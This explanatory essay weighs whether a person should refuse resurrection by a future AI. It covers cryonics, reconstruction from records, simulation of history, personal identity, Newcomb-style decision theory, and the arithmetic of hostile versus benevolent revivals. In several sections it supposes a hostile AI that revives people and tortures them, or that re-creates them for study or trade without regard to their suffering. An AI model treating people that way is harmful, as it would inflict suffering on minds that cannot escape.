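# Refusing Resurrection by a Future AI: Decision Theory, Threats and Simulated Copies

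## What would it mean to be resurrected by a future AI, and to refuse?

Technological resurrection is the idea that dead people could live again if someone recovers enough information about them and builds a mind from it. The information might come from a preserved brain, from records, or from a computer simulation of the past. Most writers who take the idea seriously expect an advanced AI to do this. Some people who find the idea credible would rather not be resurrected.

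Suppose one such person, Anna, thinks that whichever AI gains the power to bring people back may well be cruel. She signs a note saying "do not revive me" and leaves copies where a future archivist would find them. A friend tells her this has made things worse, because a kind AI would respect the note and a cruel one would ignore it. If she ever does wake up, it is now more likely that a cruel AI woke her. *You Only Live Twice*, Alexey Turchin's paper on resurrection by simulation, makes this argument. To judge it, we need some idea of how anyone could bring Anna back, whether the person who woke up would be Anna, and how a note written today could affect what an AI does long after her death.

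### Three routes back

Nobody has yet revived a dead person by any of the proposed methods. In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov set out to list every method compatible with current science and state that none is possible today.

Brain preservation is the least speculative route to resurrection. In cryonics, technicians replace a dead person's blood with a kind of antifreeze and cool the body to the temperature of liquid nitrogen, about −196 °C. Song and Dever explain in *Brain Freeze* that chemical reactions slow by half with every 10 °C of cooling, so 22 halvings stretch one second of decay over 48 days. Aurelia Song also developed a newer method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. It starts by pumping in a fixative that locks the brain's proteins in place. This keeps very fine structure intact, but nobody knows how to undo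 the fixation, so thawing and restarting the brain is not an option. Anyone who chooses this method is betting that a later technology will read the brain as information.

For this route to work, a team has to start soon after the heart stops. In experiments on cats that Song and Dever describe, a 30-minute wait caused extensive damage at the synapses, the junctions between neurons. Memory and personality also have to be stored in the brain's structure, not in its ongoing activity. There is decent evidence for this. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, points to a surgical procedure in which deep cooling temporarily silences the brain's electrical activity, and patients wake with their long-term memories and personality largely intact. Finally, someone has to repair the tissue or run the mind on a computer, which researchers call whole brain emulation.

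That last step is a long way off, even for flies. Mineault (2026) explained why in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, published in September after a burst of online demos built on a new map of a fruit fly's nervous system. The map records how many connections run between each pair of neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of each cell. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion connections.

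Two recent surveys measured opinion on whether a well-preserved brain still holds the person. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that a brain preserved by the aldehyde method would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, and a 40% chance that it could in theory support a whole brain emulation. Answers on memory clustered around 75% and 10%, so the median reflects a split field more than a typical opinion. The respondents' median date for the first human emulation was 2125.

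Physicians were less optimistic than neuroscientists. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 334 US physicians. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that a patient preserved under ideal conditions would retain enough for revival to be possible some day, and 47% found the idea of revival somewhat or very implausible. There is reason to be cautious about both surveys' estimates, because fewer than one in eight of the neuroscientists who received an invitation responded, and one of the three researchers behind both surveys works at a foundation devoted to preservation.

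More importantly, both numbers assume a near-perfect procedure, so neither is the chance of waking up. If Anna thought there was an even chance that a team would preserve her that well, and an even chance that anybody would later be able and willing to revive her, the physicians' 25.5% would drop to about 6%.

Reconstruction from records does not require the brain. Turchin (2018), in *Digital Immortality*, proposes that people collect diaries, video, DNA and test results, from which a future AI would build a model of them. It could start with a general model of a human mind and adjust it until its behaviour matches the record. Turchin calls this "plan C", after life extension and cryonics, and offers two standards for success. Under the strict standard, the copy may differ from the original by no more than a person changes over one night's sleep, which Turchin roughly translates into 99.9%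 similarity in behaviour. The mild standard allows a difference as large as forgetting the past year, as long as the person, her friends and her family would still recognise the copy as her. The difficulty is that many different minds could have said and done the things on record. Turchin accepts in the later paper that adjusting a general model alone might yield something closer to a very advanced chatbot.

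### Simulating the past

The third route is to simulate history with the dead inside it. Jacob Cannell sketched this in a 2012 forum post, *Resurrection through simulation*, and Turchin worked it up into a procedure, the "resurrectional simulation":

1. The AI gathers every trace of the past it can find, including texts, video, brain scans and DNA from old graves.
2. It runs a simulation of human history from known starting conditions and steers it towards known outcomes. Homer has to end up writing the *Iliad*. Where someone left almost no trace, the AI either generates a person at random or uses a stand-in like the background characters of a video game.
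3. Whenever a simulated person dies, the AI saves the state of that mind.
4. It skips episodes of unbearable suffering and fills in only their after-effects.
5. At the end it holds approximate models of most of the people who ever lived.
6. It moves these minds into a second simulation, an "afterlife" that may at first look the way their religion led them to expect, and gradually teaches them where they really are.

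Turchin argues that simulating everybody would take fewer resources per person than simulating one person alone. One person's life can't be simulated without large parts of the lives around it, and a single fact is often evidence about many people's minds. If a town had a tower, for example, everyone who lived there knew about it. The computing for everybody might still take the resources of an entire solar system.

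One objection is that history is chaotic. We can't forecast the weather a month ahead, so recomputing a human life seems impossible. Cannell answers that the simulator isn't forecasting, because it already has evidence about how things turned out and only needs to find a path consistent with that evidence. This is right, but a path consistent with the evidence need not be the one that actually happened.

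Turchin calls this the lost-information problem, and it gets rapidly worse for people further back in time. The proposed fix is to choose the missing details at random. Bob remembers a dead friend as John S. but can't recall whether the surname was Smith or Simpson. It was Smith, but Bob tosses a quantum coin, gets Simpson, and revives the wrong man. Now suppose that in another universe the friend really was John Simpson, and another Bob tosses the same coin. Each toss yields Smith in half of its branches and Simpson in the other half, so across the two universes each man comes back as often as he lived. Without a multiverse in which the other Bobs also follow this procedure, Bob has only revived a lookalike.

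Turchin and Chernyakov rank cryonics as the most likely route to resurrection because it makes the fewest assumptions about minds and future technology. They rank reconstruction from records second and treat everything else as more hypothetical. That ordering seems sensible, though even cryonics depends on civilisation surviving and on somebody in the future wanting to revive the dead.

### Would it be you?

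Almost everything in the debate about refusal depends on the assumption that a good enough copy of you is you, or at least matters to you as you matter to yourself. Resurrection by repairing the original brain might be the only exception. Turchin accepts the assumption, arguing that if there is no soul, a copy that could never discover from the inside that it was a copy has everything identity requires.

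Turchin and Chernyakov are more guarded. They separate informational identity, which is how similar two minds are, from observer identity, which is whether my exact copy would be me. One could measure the similarity of two minds, but nobody knows how to measure observer identity. They advise leaving that question to future science and preserving as much as possible in the meantime.

Commenters on Cannell's post disagreed about whether a mind with the same pattern but a different causal history would be the same person. One doubted it. In an ordinary upload, the new mind comes from the old one, but if an unrelated process happened to produce the same pattern after your death, it is much less clear that you would have survived. Another replied that a stored mind is a string of bits, and nothing in the bits shows where they came from, so nobody could ever tell an upload from an identical file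 produced at random.

The reply shows that no test could separate the two files, but not that there is nothing left to care about. A third commenter argued that a selfish person who knew they would not "continue into" the upload wouldn't bother uploading. The dispute remains open, and it may be enough for Anna to treat it as a matter of degree. If she gives a 30% chance to the view that a copy would be her, she has reason to weigh the copy's torment at roughly three-tenths of her own, on top of whatever concern she would have for a stranger.

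If Anna rejects the assumption outright, then no simulation will ever torture her or give her a happy afterlife. The friend's warning no longer applies either, since there are no revivals of her to divide between kind AIs and cruel ones. She might still want to refuse for somebody else's sake, because a mind with her memories could suffer even if it wasn't her, and she may feel some responsibility for it, much as people hesitate to have a child in dangerous times. If she denies only that a copy would be her, and would count her own repaired brain as herself, then preservation is the only route that affects her, and she only has to decline it.

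### What refusing involves

The outcome Anna fears is often called an "s-risk", short for suffering risk. Strictly, the term refers to suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything Earth has seen. Writers on resurrection also use it for the endless torment of a single person, as Turchin does when discussing an AI that revives people and tortures them for eternity. The distinction matters because Anna's note might conceivably change what happens to her, but it would hardly change an astronomical total. A hostile AI might also cause suffering without being sadistic, if it re-created people to study them and didn't care whether they suffered.

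Refusing can mean several things. Anna's note expresses a wish but doesn't change her brain or her records. Declining preservation would leave nobody with the material needed for the most plausible route. Leaving few records would make the other two routes harder, but this is much more difficult to do thoroughly, because traces of Anna survive in other people's photographs and letters, and a simulator of all history could fill in some of the rest from what it knew about her neighbours. The most likely form of revival is therefore the easiest for her to avoid, since the far-fetched ones don't need her cooperation.

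A person may not need to do anything to refuse. Turchin suggests that a simulator could treat the wish to be revived as a feature of a modelled mind, and never run any model in which "resurrection preference = false". Under that policy, Anna could avoid revival without leaving a written refusal, because the AI would infer from everything else it knew about her that she would have said no.

### A refusal that an AI reads, and one that it predicts

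Suppose the AI finds Anna's note in an archive, reads it and leaves her alone. This is ordinary causation, however long the delay, and it requires no unusual philosophy. She wrote the note, it survived, and the AI responded to it. If she had thrown it away, the AI would have acted differently. A will works the same way. The practical risks are that the note is lost or that the AI ignores it.

Now suppose the note burns the day after she writes it and no trace of it survives. The AI has her DNA, her school essays and some letters from her twenties. From these it builds a model of how she thinks, concludes that someone like her would refuse, and acts on that conclusion. Given the same essays and letters, the AI would have done the same thing if she had never written the note. But her choice and the AI's conduct are still connected, because the AI modelled the way of thinking that led her to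 write it. If the AI models people accurately, it will mostly treat them according to whether they actually refused.

Philosophers and forum writers call a connection like this acausal because it depends on one agent predicting or resembling the other, and the one who chooses doesn't influence the one who responds. In practice the two cases can mix, since an AI might read some of what Anna wrote and guess the rest. They still need separate treatment, because everyone agrees that Anna should consider what her note will cause, but theories of rational choice differ on whether she should also consider what her choice merely indicates about an AI's prediction of her.

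## How can a choice made now be linked to what a future AI does?

The standard test case for links that rest on prediction alone is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

You are standing in front of two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time studied you. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Nothing you do now can change what is in the box.

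### Three ways to value an act

Causal, evidential and logical decision theorists all choose the act with the highest expected utility. They calculate it by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives their rules in a common notation. In a slightly simplified version, E[U | ...] is the utility you should expect on average, given whatever follows the bar.

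Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses

E[U | act = a, observations]

You suppose you have learned that you will do a, and ask how well you would then expect things to go. Everything correlated with the act varies with it, including events in the past. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor expected it. In dollars:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
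- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990 = 11,000

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses

E[U | do(act = a), observations]

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting the act as if from outside, which cuts its ties to whatever normally leads you to choose it. Only the effects of the act vary. The contents of the opaque box aren't an effect of your choice, so their probability stays at whatever you already thought it was. Call it p:

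- One box: p × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only one, for every value of p. A predictor who can follow this reasoning will leave that one box empty, so causal decision theorists typically get $1,000.

The logical decision theories use

E[U | do(rule = r)]

Here you set the rule that turns your observations into acts, and you set it everywhere it operates, which includes any accurate model of you in a predictor's head. Whatever depends on the rule varies, and everything else stays fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, worked through the sums for their own version:

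- Rule "take one box": 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Rule "take both": 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

These figures are the same as evidential decision theory's, but the justification is different. Yudkowsky and Soares, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare you and the predictor's model of you to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both will give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stays the same. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. It requires more than correlation. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

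The difference shows up when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone modelling you. In the standard example, a lesion makes people love smoking and separately gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist seems bound to give up smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Causal and functional decision theorists smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares think this example is confused, partly because a person who notices her own craving already has that evidence. They prefer a case where you can take either $1 or $100, and there is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will flip your choice and leave you with a $1,000 hospital bill. An evidential decision theorist who believes she nearly always takes the $1 will take it, because taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had hit her.

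Anna could run into the same problem. Suppose people mostly write notes like hers when AI development is going badly. Then her writing one is some evidence that a hostile AI is coming. Under EDT, this is a reason not to write it, unless she already knows how development is going. Under the other theories it is irrelevant, because her note doesn't make the AI any more hostile.

For an evidential decision theorist to take one box, the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) shows that, with a predictor of accuracy R, one box is better when R × 1,000,000 is more than 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005. The threshold depends on the ratio of the small sum to the large one. If what you stand to lose is a million times what you give up to avoid losing it, the threshold drops to 0.5000005. This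 is why even a very faint link to a future AI can look important to someone who fears endless torment and only has to sign a note, or not sign it.

### Playing against a copy of yourself

An AI that can revive people could run a simulated copy of Anna as well as predict her. Decision theorists study this kind of link with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical players. In the version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), two copies of one deterministic program must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

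A causal decision theorist gives some probability p to the copy cooperating, and holds it fixed:

- Cooperate: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p
- Defect: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so both copies defect and each gets 1. For an evidential decision theorist, cooperating is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates:

- Cooperate: 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2
- Defect: 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1

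A logical decision theorist gets the same 2 and 1 by setting the output of the program both players run. The causal sum gives weight to impossible outcomes in which the copies act differently.

MacDermott and colleagues trace the dispute to an ambiguity in what it means to change your choice. If you and your twin are compiled from the same source code, you can imagine altering only the compiled program on your own machine, which leaves your twin as it was. You can also imagine the source code compiling differently everywhere, which changes your twin too. CDT uses the first, physical change, while functional decision theory (FDT) uses the second, logical one.

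Evidential decision theory can favor cooperating even with an imperfect copy. If your opponent matches your choice 90% of the time, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for cooperating and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 for defecting. But with these payoffs, cooperating is better only if the opponent matches your choice more than 75% of the time, a far stricter requirement than in Newcomb's problem. A rough reconstruction of Anna might not meet it.

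Soares and Fallenstein also point out that what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends depends on when the copying happens. Under CDT, a program that can rewrite itself before it is copied should become a cooperator, because the rewrite causes the copy to cooperate too. Once the copy exists, CDT gives the program no reason to make the same change. No AI has copied Anna yet, so even on strictly causal grounds she has a reason to care what kind of mind a future AI would copy.

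### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein trace updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in a 2009 forum post, to two ideas. The first is to choose the output of your decision procedure rather than a physical act, which is what CDT has you choose. They credit this idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose version is timeless decision theory, and to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who reached it independently. The second is to choose the policy that looked best before you observed anything, where a policy assigns an act to every observation you might make. The original timeless decision theory lacks this second idea, so its agent updates her beliefs on what she has seen and then decides.

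FDT is the later and more formal presentation. The formula Yudkowsky and Soares published picks an output for the observation at hand, but they say they prefer a version that chooses among policies, which is very close to Dai's theory. Neither version conditions on the observation in the usual way, which is what "updateless" means.

The effect is easiest to see if we make both boxes transparent. The predictor now puts in the million only if she expects you to leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. You look, and both are full. CDT and EDT agree that you should take everything, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and there is nothing left to find out. An updateless agent compares policies as they looked beforehand, assuming she would take both boxes if she found the million missing:

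- Leave the thousand if both are full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
- Take both if both are full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

She therefore leaves the thousand, even though she can see the million. Most people who have considered the case think this is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that anyone who knew the test was coming would gladly commit to leaving the thousand, and that it should be rational to do what you would have committed to doing. By the same reasoning, an updateless agent can refuse a blackmailer whose demand has already arrived.

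| | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma with an exact copy | Both boxes transparent | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | defect | both boxes | smoke |
| EDT | one box | cooperate | both boxes | refrain |
| FDT | one box | cooperate | one box | smoke |

MacDermott and colleagues add that an updateless version of CDT would also take one box in the transparent case, because it ignores the observation. The logical notion of causation makes no difference there, though it does against the copy.

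### What a link to a future AI would need

Anna would have to establish three things that are simply given in Newcomb's problem. The AI must be good at modelling her choice, it must treat her differently depending on the result, and she must know enough about both to tell which choice leads to which treatment.

A future AI could probably predict Anna moderately well. Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet and reading, and perhaps in how they approach Newcomb's problem. Someone with the church membership lists or the library's lending records might get 80% of predictions right without any exotic technology. Near-perfect accuracy is much harder. Neal argues that it would take a detailed simulation of a person's thoughts and surroundings, because a choice can depend on whether a certain memory surfaces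 or a pencil lead breaks. Present technology is far from this, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a brain. A program on a digital computer is much easier to predict, since anyone who has it can copy it exactly and run the copy first.

The AI Anna worries about may have far better technology than ours, but it can only use what survives of her. Her letters won't show which memory came to mind on the evening she wrote the note. A well-preserved brain might, but it would probably also contain her memory of writing the note. An AI that read that memory would be responding to something she did, which is ordinary causation. The most accurate link between her choice and the AI's response is therefore one that a causal decision theorist already takes into account.

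Even if the AI's predictions are accurate on average, Anna may learn nothing from that about her own case. Neal discusses a philosophy student whose predictor asked her only whether she studied philosophy. She knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so before she decides, she can work out that the opaque box is empty, and her decision adds no evidence. Anna would be in the same position if she knew what her old essays reveal. If they make her sound like someone who would refuse, an AI with no other evidence will treat her as a refuser even if she changes her mind tonight.

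A good track record also doesn't show that the prediction depends on how you decide. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, made this precise with structural equations, a tool that statisticians use to separate causes from correlations. In the model, your decision theory affects your choice, and it may also affect the prediction, for example through eye movements that the predictor measures. Let x be the small sum and z the large one. Let c be the chance that the predictor expects you to take both boxes if you follow CDT, and e the same chance if you follow EDT. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to favour one box, the expected winnings are:

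- CDT: x + z × (1 − c)
- EDT: z × (1 − e)

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory (CDT) earns more on average than evidential decision theory (EDT) when following CDT instead of EDT raises the chance of an empty box by less than the smaller sum divided by the larger. With the usual sums of $1,000 and $1 million, that threshold is 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, the chance of an empty box is the same under either theory, and CDT earns $1,000 more on average. If following CDT raises that chance by 50 percentage points, EDT earns $499,000 more on average.

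Sjölander compares the theories from the position of a policymaker who could choose one theory to teach everyone before the predictor makes its predictions. A causal decision theorist can accept the result, hope to be taught evidential decision theory, and still take both boxes if she isn't.

So Anna should ask whether the AI's picture of her would be different if she reasoned differently. The essays she wrote at fifteen would be the same either way, but the letters she writes next year may differ, only because her reasoning will affect what she writes. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already filled the box. The AI doesn't exist yet, so Anna can still influence much of what will shape its response to her in the ordinary causal way. An acausal link could matter only for what she can't influence that way.

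Even perfect prediction creates no link if the AI doesn't act on it. An AI that simulated our century out of historical curiosity might know who would have refused and still treat everyone alike. It is also not obvious whether the AI would adapt to the human or the human to the AI. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game, which they credit to Vladimir Slepnev, where a human plays against an updateless agent that can simulate her completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human reasons that the agent will foresee whatever she does, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so it ends up with less money than the human despite being the better predictor.

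Anna's knowledge of the AI is the weakest part of the link. A player in Newcomb's problem knows the predictor's record and the rule for filling the box, whereas Anna would be guessing about a program that nobody has written. The logical theories make this harder, since they require a map of everything that depends on her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a general method for drawing such a map, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. It isn't even clear how to recognise the same algorithm written in another programming language.

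Suppose Anna ignores all that and decides that writing the note would raise the chance of the AI predicting a refusal by 40 percentage points. She gives a 5% probability to an AI that harms people it expects to refuse, and 5% to one that harms people it expects to accept. Writing the note then adds 0.4 × 5 = 2 percentage points to her risk from the first and takes 2 points off her risk from the second, so the link gives her no reason to write it or not to. If she instead gave them 6% and 5%, the note would add 0.4 points to her total risk. The note's effect on her risk therefore depends on the difference between two probabilities for which she has almost no evidence.

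People can easily believe in a link that doesn't exist. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran versions of Newcomb's problem with 1,305 participants, most of whom played for a guaranteed $1 and a possible $3. They told participants that an AI had predicted their choices, but no AI had. In the largest experiment, 42% to 45% of people took only the uncertain box when they believed an AI had filled it, compared with 15% when they believed a random process had. In another, the supposed AI predicted "both boxes" five times in a row regardless of what people did, and 31% still took only one box in the final round.

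Participants in the largest experiment had no information about the AI's accuracy and estimated it at about 62% on average. Naito and Shirado note that giving up the dollar can be rational for someone who reasons evidentially. But if R is the AI's accuracy, one box is worth 3R dollars and both are worth 4 − 3R, so one-boxing is worth more only when the accuracy is above two-thirds. At 62%, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14. Some participants will have estimated a higher accuracy than the average, but one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates, so most one-boxers don't seem to have been following evidential decision theory correctly.

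### Should such a link count at all?

The main argument for counting these links is that people who count them win more money when the predictor is accurate. At 99% accuracy, a hundred one-boxers can expect to win $99 million in total, while a hundred two-boxers can expect $1.1 million.

Causal decision theorists usually answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. They argue that someone could also reward people who always pick the alphabetically first option, and that this wouldn't show we should choose alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a prize for choosing alphabetically rewards a particular way of thinking, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she expects you to do. Anyone who predictably takes one box can get the million, whatever their reasons. This answers the charge that the problem is unfair, but it leaves open what to do once the prediction has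 been made.

Causal decision theorists also argue from dominance, since taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off whatever the opaque box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this comparison changes your choice while holding the prediction fixed, and that whether to hold it fixed is the point in dispute. They add that a causal decision theorist would bind herself to take one box if offered the chance before the prediction. Some defenders of causal decision theory accept this, but hold that a rational person can want to bind herself in advance and still have no reason to take one box later.

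Neal's argument against counting the links starts from a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes a single prediction for everybody. If most people in the population would take one box, she puts $1 million in every opaque box. Otherwise, she leaves them all empty. You know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. If you think you are typical, choosing one box gives you 80% confidence that the opaque boxes are full. The expected payoffs, based on that evidence, are $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both. Yet everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always end up $1,000 richer than one-boxers, and the argument from getting rich favours taking both boxes in this variant.

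Neal thinks the same holds when a predictor sorts people into categories and makes a separate prediction for each person. Some common cause, such as upbringing or genes, would connect your choice to the prediction. Neal argues that you would take both boxes if you knew exactly what the cause was, so not knowing shouldn't change your mind. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, had already answered an argument of this kind. He says your choice is evidence about the box only until you learn about the cause, so the two problems may have different answers. Neal isn't persuaded, and also recommends defecting in a prisoner's dilemma between two similar strangers, since defectors in any one population do better than cooperators. That argument doesn't apply to exact copies, because neither copy can defect alone.

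Neal makes an exception for a predictor who simulates your thoughts. In that case you should take one box, even under causal decision theory (CDT), because you might be the simulation whose choice determines what goes in the box.

This puts Neal closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than the two-boxing conclusion suggests. If a predictor goes by bowling scores, the prediction doesn't depend on your decision procedure, and a functional decision theorist should take both boxes too. They disagree about predictors who reason about your reasoning without simulating it. Neal doubts that such predictors could be very accurate about human beings, whose deliberations wander. That is plausible for most people, but not for someone who always applies a known rule. Anybody who knows that a person follows FDT can work out with pencil and paper that she will take one box, without creating a simulated person.

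Anna isn't that consistent. She is still arguing with her friend about whether the note was a mistake, and an AI with only her old letters would have little basis for predicting what she decided.

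## Does refusing make a hostile resurrection more likely?

The friend's warning to Anna follows Turchin's argument, which has four steps:

1. A benevolent reviver cares what Anna wanted, so it will leave her dead if she refused.
2. A hostile reviver doesn't care what she wanted, so it will revive her anyway.
3. If she refuses and an AI revives her all the same, that AI is therefore more likely to be hostile.
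4. So a person who refuses because she fears a hostile AI makes it more likely that she will end up in its hands.

Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Turchin's paper moves from step 3 to step 4 in two sentences. The first is about the "relative chances" of revival by an unfriendly AI. In the second, which begins "in other words", Turchin drops "relative" and writes that the refuser "increases her chances to find herself in the hands of the evil AI". Turchin concludes that a kind AI probably shouldn't take such a refusal literally, and should ask what the person would have wanted if she had known these odds. In a forum discussion of cryonics, Turchin worded the claim more carefully, saying only that refusing makes hostile futures a larger share of those a person still has.

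### A thousand futures

Suppose Anna faces 1,000 equally likely futures. In 90 of them a benevolent reviver would bring her back, in 10 a hostile one would, and in the other 900 nobody revives her. If she does nothing, 10 of her 100 revivals, or 10%, are hostile.

Now she writes the note. Benevolent revivers honour it in 80 of their 90 futures. In the other 10, they never find it or they decide she would have changed her mind. That leaves 10 benevolent revivals and 10 hostile ones, so the hostile share of her revivals rises from 10% to 50%. But a hostile AI revives her in the same 10 futures out of 1,000 whether or not she writes the note.

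In general, the hostile share of revivals after a written refusal is

h / (h + (1 − r)b)

where h is the number of futures with a hostile reviver, b is the number with a benevolent one, and r is the fraction of benevolent revivers who honour the refusal. Here r is 80/90, so the share is 10 / (10 + 10), or one half. As r approaches 1 the share approaches 100%, even if hostile revivers are extremely rare. The number of hostile revivals is just h, and r has no effect on it.

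The total share of hostile revival, meaning its fraction of all 1,000 futures, stays at 1%, while its relative share, meaning its fraction of only those futures in which Anna exists again, rises to 50%. Similarly, if a householder puts up a "no salesmen" sign, the salesmen who still ring the bell will be pushier on average because the polite ones stay away, but the sign doesn't bring any extra pushy ones to the door.

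The friend could still be right that the note was a mistake. It prevented 80 benevolent revivals, which Anna might have enjoyed, and didn't protect her from any hostile ones. But if she doesn't want anyone to revive her, however kindly, the note gets her what she wants in those 80 futures and leaves her no worse off in the rest.

### Refusals that remove the means

Declining preservation also stops revivers who would ignore a note, provided they need the brain. Suppose Anna declines it and also leaves few records, so that she is revived in only 1 benevolent and 2 hostile futures. More hostile futures might remain because a hostile AI might accept a less accurate copy. Hostile revivals now make up two-thirds of all revivals, the highest proportion so far, but their number has fallen from 10 to 2.

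| | Benevolent revivals | Hostile revivals | No revival | Relative share that is hostile | Total share that is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 90 | 10 | 900 | 10% | 1% |
| Written note | 10 | 10 | 980 | 50% | 1% |
| No preservation, few records | 1 | 2 | 997 | 67% | 0.2% |

Someone in the forum discussion objected to Turchin, roughly, that many people think revival without a preserved brain is close to impossible. For them, the danger depends more on whether an AI can physically bring them back than on whether it cares about their decision.

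Whether the bottom row is worth choosing depends on what is at stake. Count non-existence as zero, let a good revival be worth G, and let a hostile one cost L. If the total share is what matters, Anna should add up the value over all the futures:

- Stay revivable: 90G − 10L
- Remove the means: G − 2L

Staying revivable is better when 89G is more than 8L, that is, when L is below about 11G. If she thinks a hostile revival would be twelve times as bad as a good one would be good, she should remove the means of reviving her.

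If the relative share is what matters, she should divide each sum by the number of revivals:

- Stay revivable: (90G − 10L) / 100 = 0.9G − 0.1L
- Remove the means: (G − 2L) / 3 ≈ 0.33G − 0.67L

For any positive G and L, staying revivable is now better by about 0.57G + 0.57L. The worse a hostile revival would be, the more strongly this rule favours staying revivable, even though staying revivable leads to five times as many hostile revivals.

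The philosopher Story (2022) argues in *Cryonics* for caution about preservation, effectively taking the total-share view. Story defines a "Trap Situation" as one where your life has permanently stopped being worth living and you can no longer end it. In one example, a company uploads a preserved person to a virtual world that she finds unbearably depressing. The company doesn't let her leave because her activity makes it money. The simulation runs a thousand times faster than ordinary life, so 50 years of operation feel to her like 50,000. Story concludes that death without preservation is arguably the safer choice because it can't lead to such a trap.

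Safety here means safety compared with being dead, and by that standard Story has a point. But that is a decisive reason only for someone who gives little weight to the good outcomes. Story admits to not knowing how likely the traps are, and a good revival could also last for 50,000 years.

The threshold of 11 depends heavily on the assumption that benevolent revivers outnumber hostile ones by nine to one. If there were 50 futures of each, and refusing still left 1 benevolent and 2 hostile, the threshold would drop to 49/48. Anna should then remove the means of revival if a hostile revival would be even slightly worse than a good one would be good.

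The forum user annabelle described this kind of change in *annabelle's shortform*. She asked why anyone would still sign up for cryonics as the risk from AI grows, since the reviver would be increasingly likely to be a misaligned AI that wanted people for its own purposes, such as trade. A customer of the cryonics company Alcor replied that preservation exposes you to that risk, but probably no more than being alive does. An AI that wanted human minds could scan intact living brains, and would have less reason to reconstruct damaged frozen ones. If that is right, part of what Anna fears could happen to her before she dies, and refusing resurrection would not help with that.

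### Which share should she care about?

Turchin answered in the forum discussion that your risk depends only on the share of revivals in which you are tormented. If an AI revives you in 1,000 of a million timelines and torments you in 700 of those, your risk is 0.7, because the 999,000 timelines in which you aren't revived don't count.

The rule gives odd results for very thorough refusals. Suppose Anna could destroy so many traces of herself that only one future in a trillion contained a revival, and that revival was hostile. Her relative share would be 100%, the worst possible score. If she then destroyed the last trace, there would be no revivals from which to calculate a share, so the rule could not be applied.

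One of Turchin's two reasons for ignoring the total share is that people could inflate it by absurd means. *Forever and Again* (Turchin, 2018) describes two women in distant parts of a very large universe who are identical except that one remembers her first cup as green and the other remembers it as yellow. Once both forget the colour, their minds are the same. If a person is only a pattern of information, each woman then exists in twice as many places as before. Forgetting a thousand bits would multiply the number of places by about 10^300. Someone could therefore increase her total share by hitting her head with a stone to make herself lose memories.

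But Anna's forgetting adds nothing to the universe. Two places still contain such a woman, and all that has changed is which of the women each one counts as herself. One of Turchin's critics in the forum suggested counting only the futures that fork from where you are now, not copies elsewhere that don't descend from you. If Anna counts that way, she gains nothing by forgetting.

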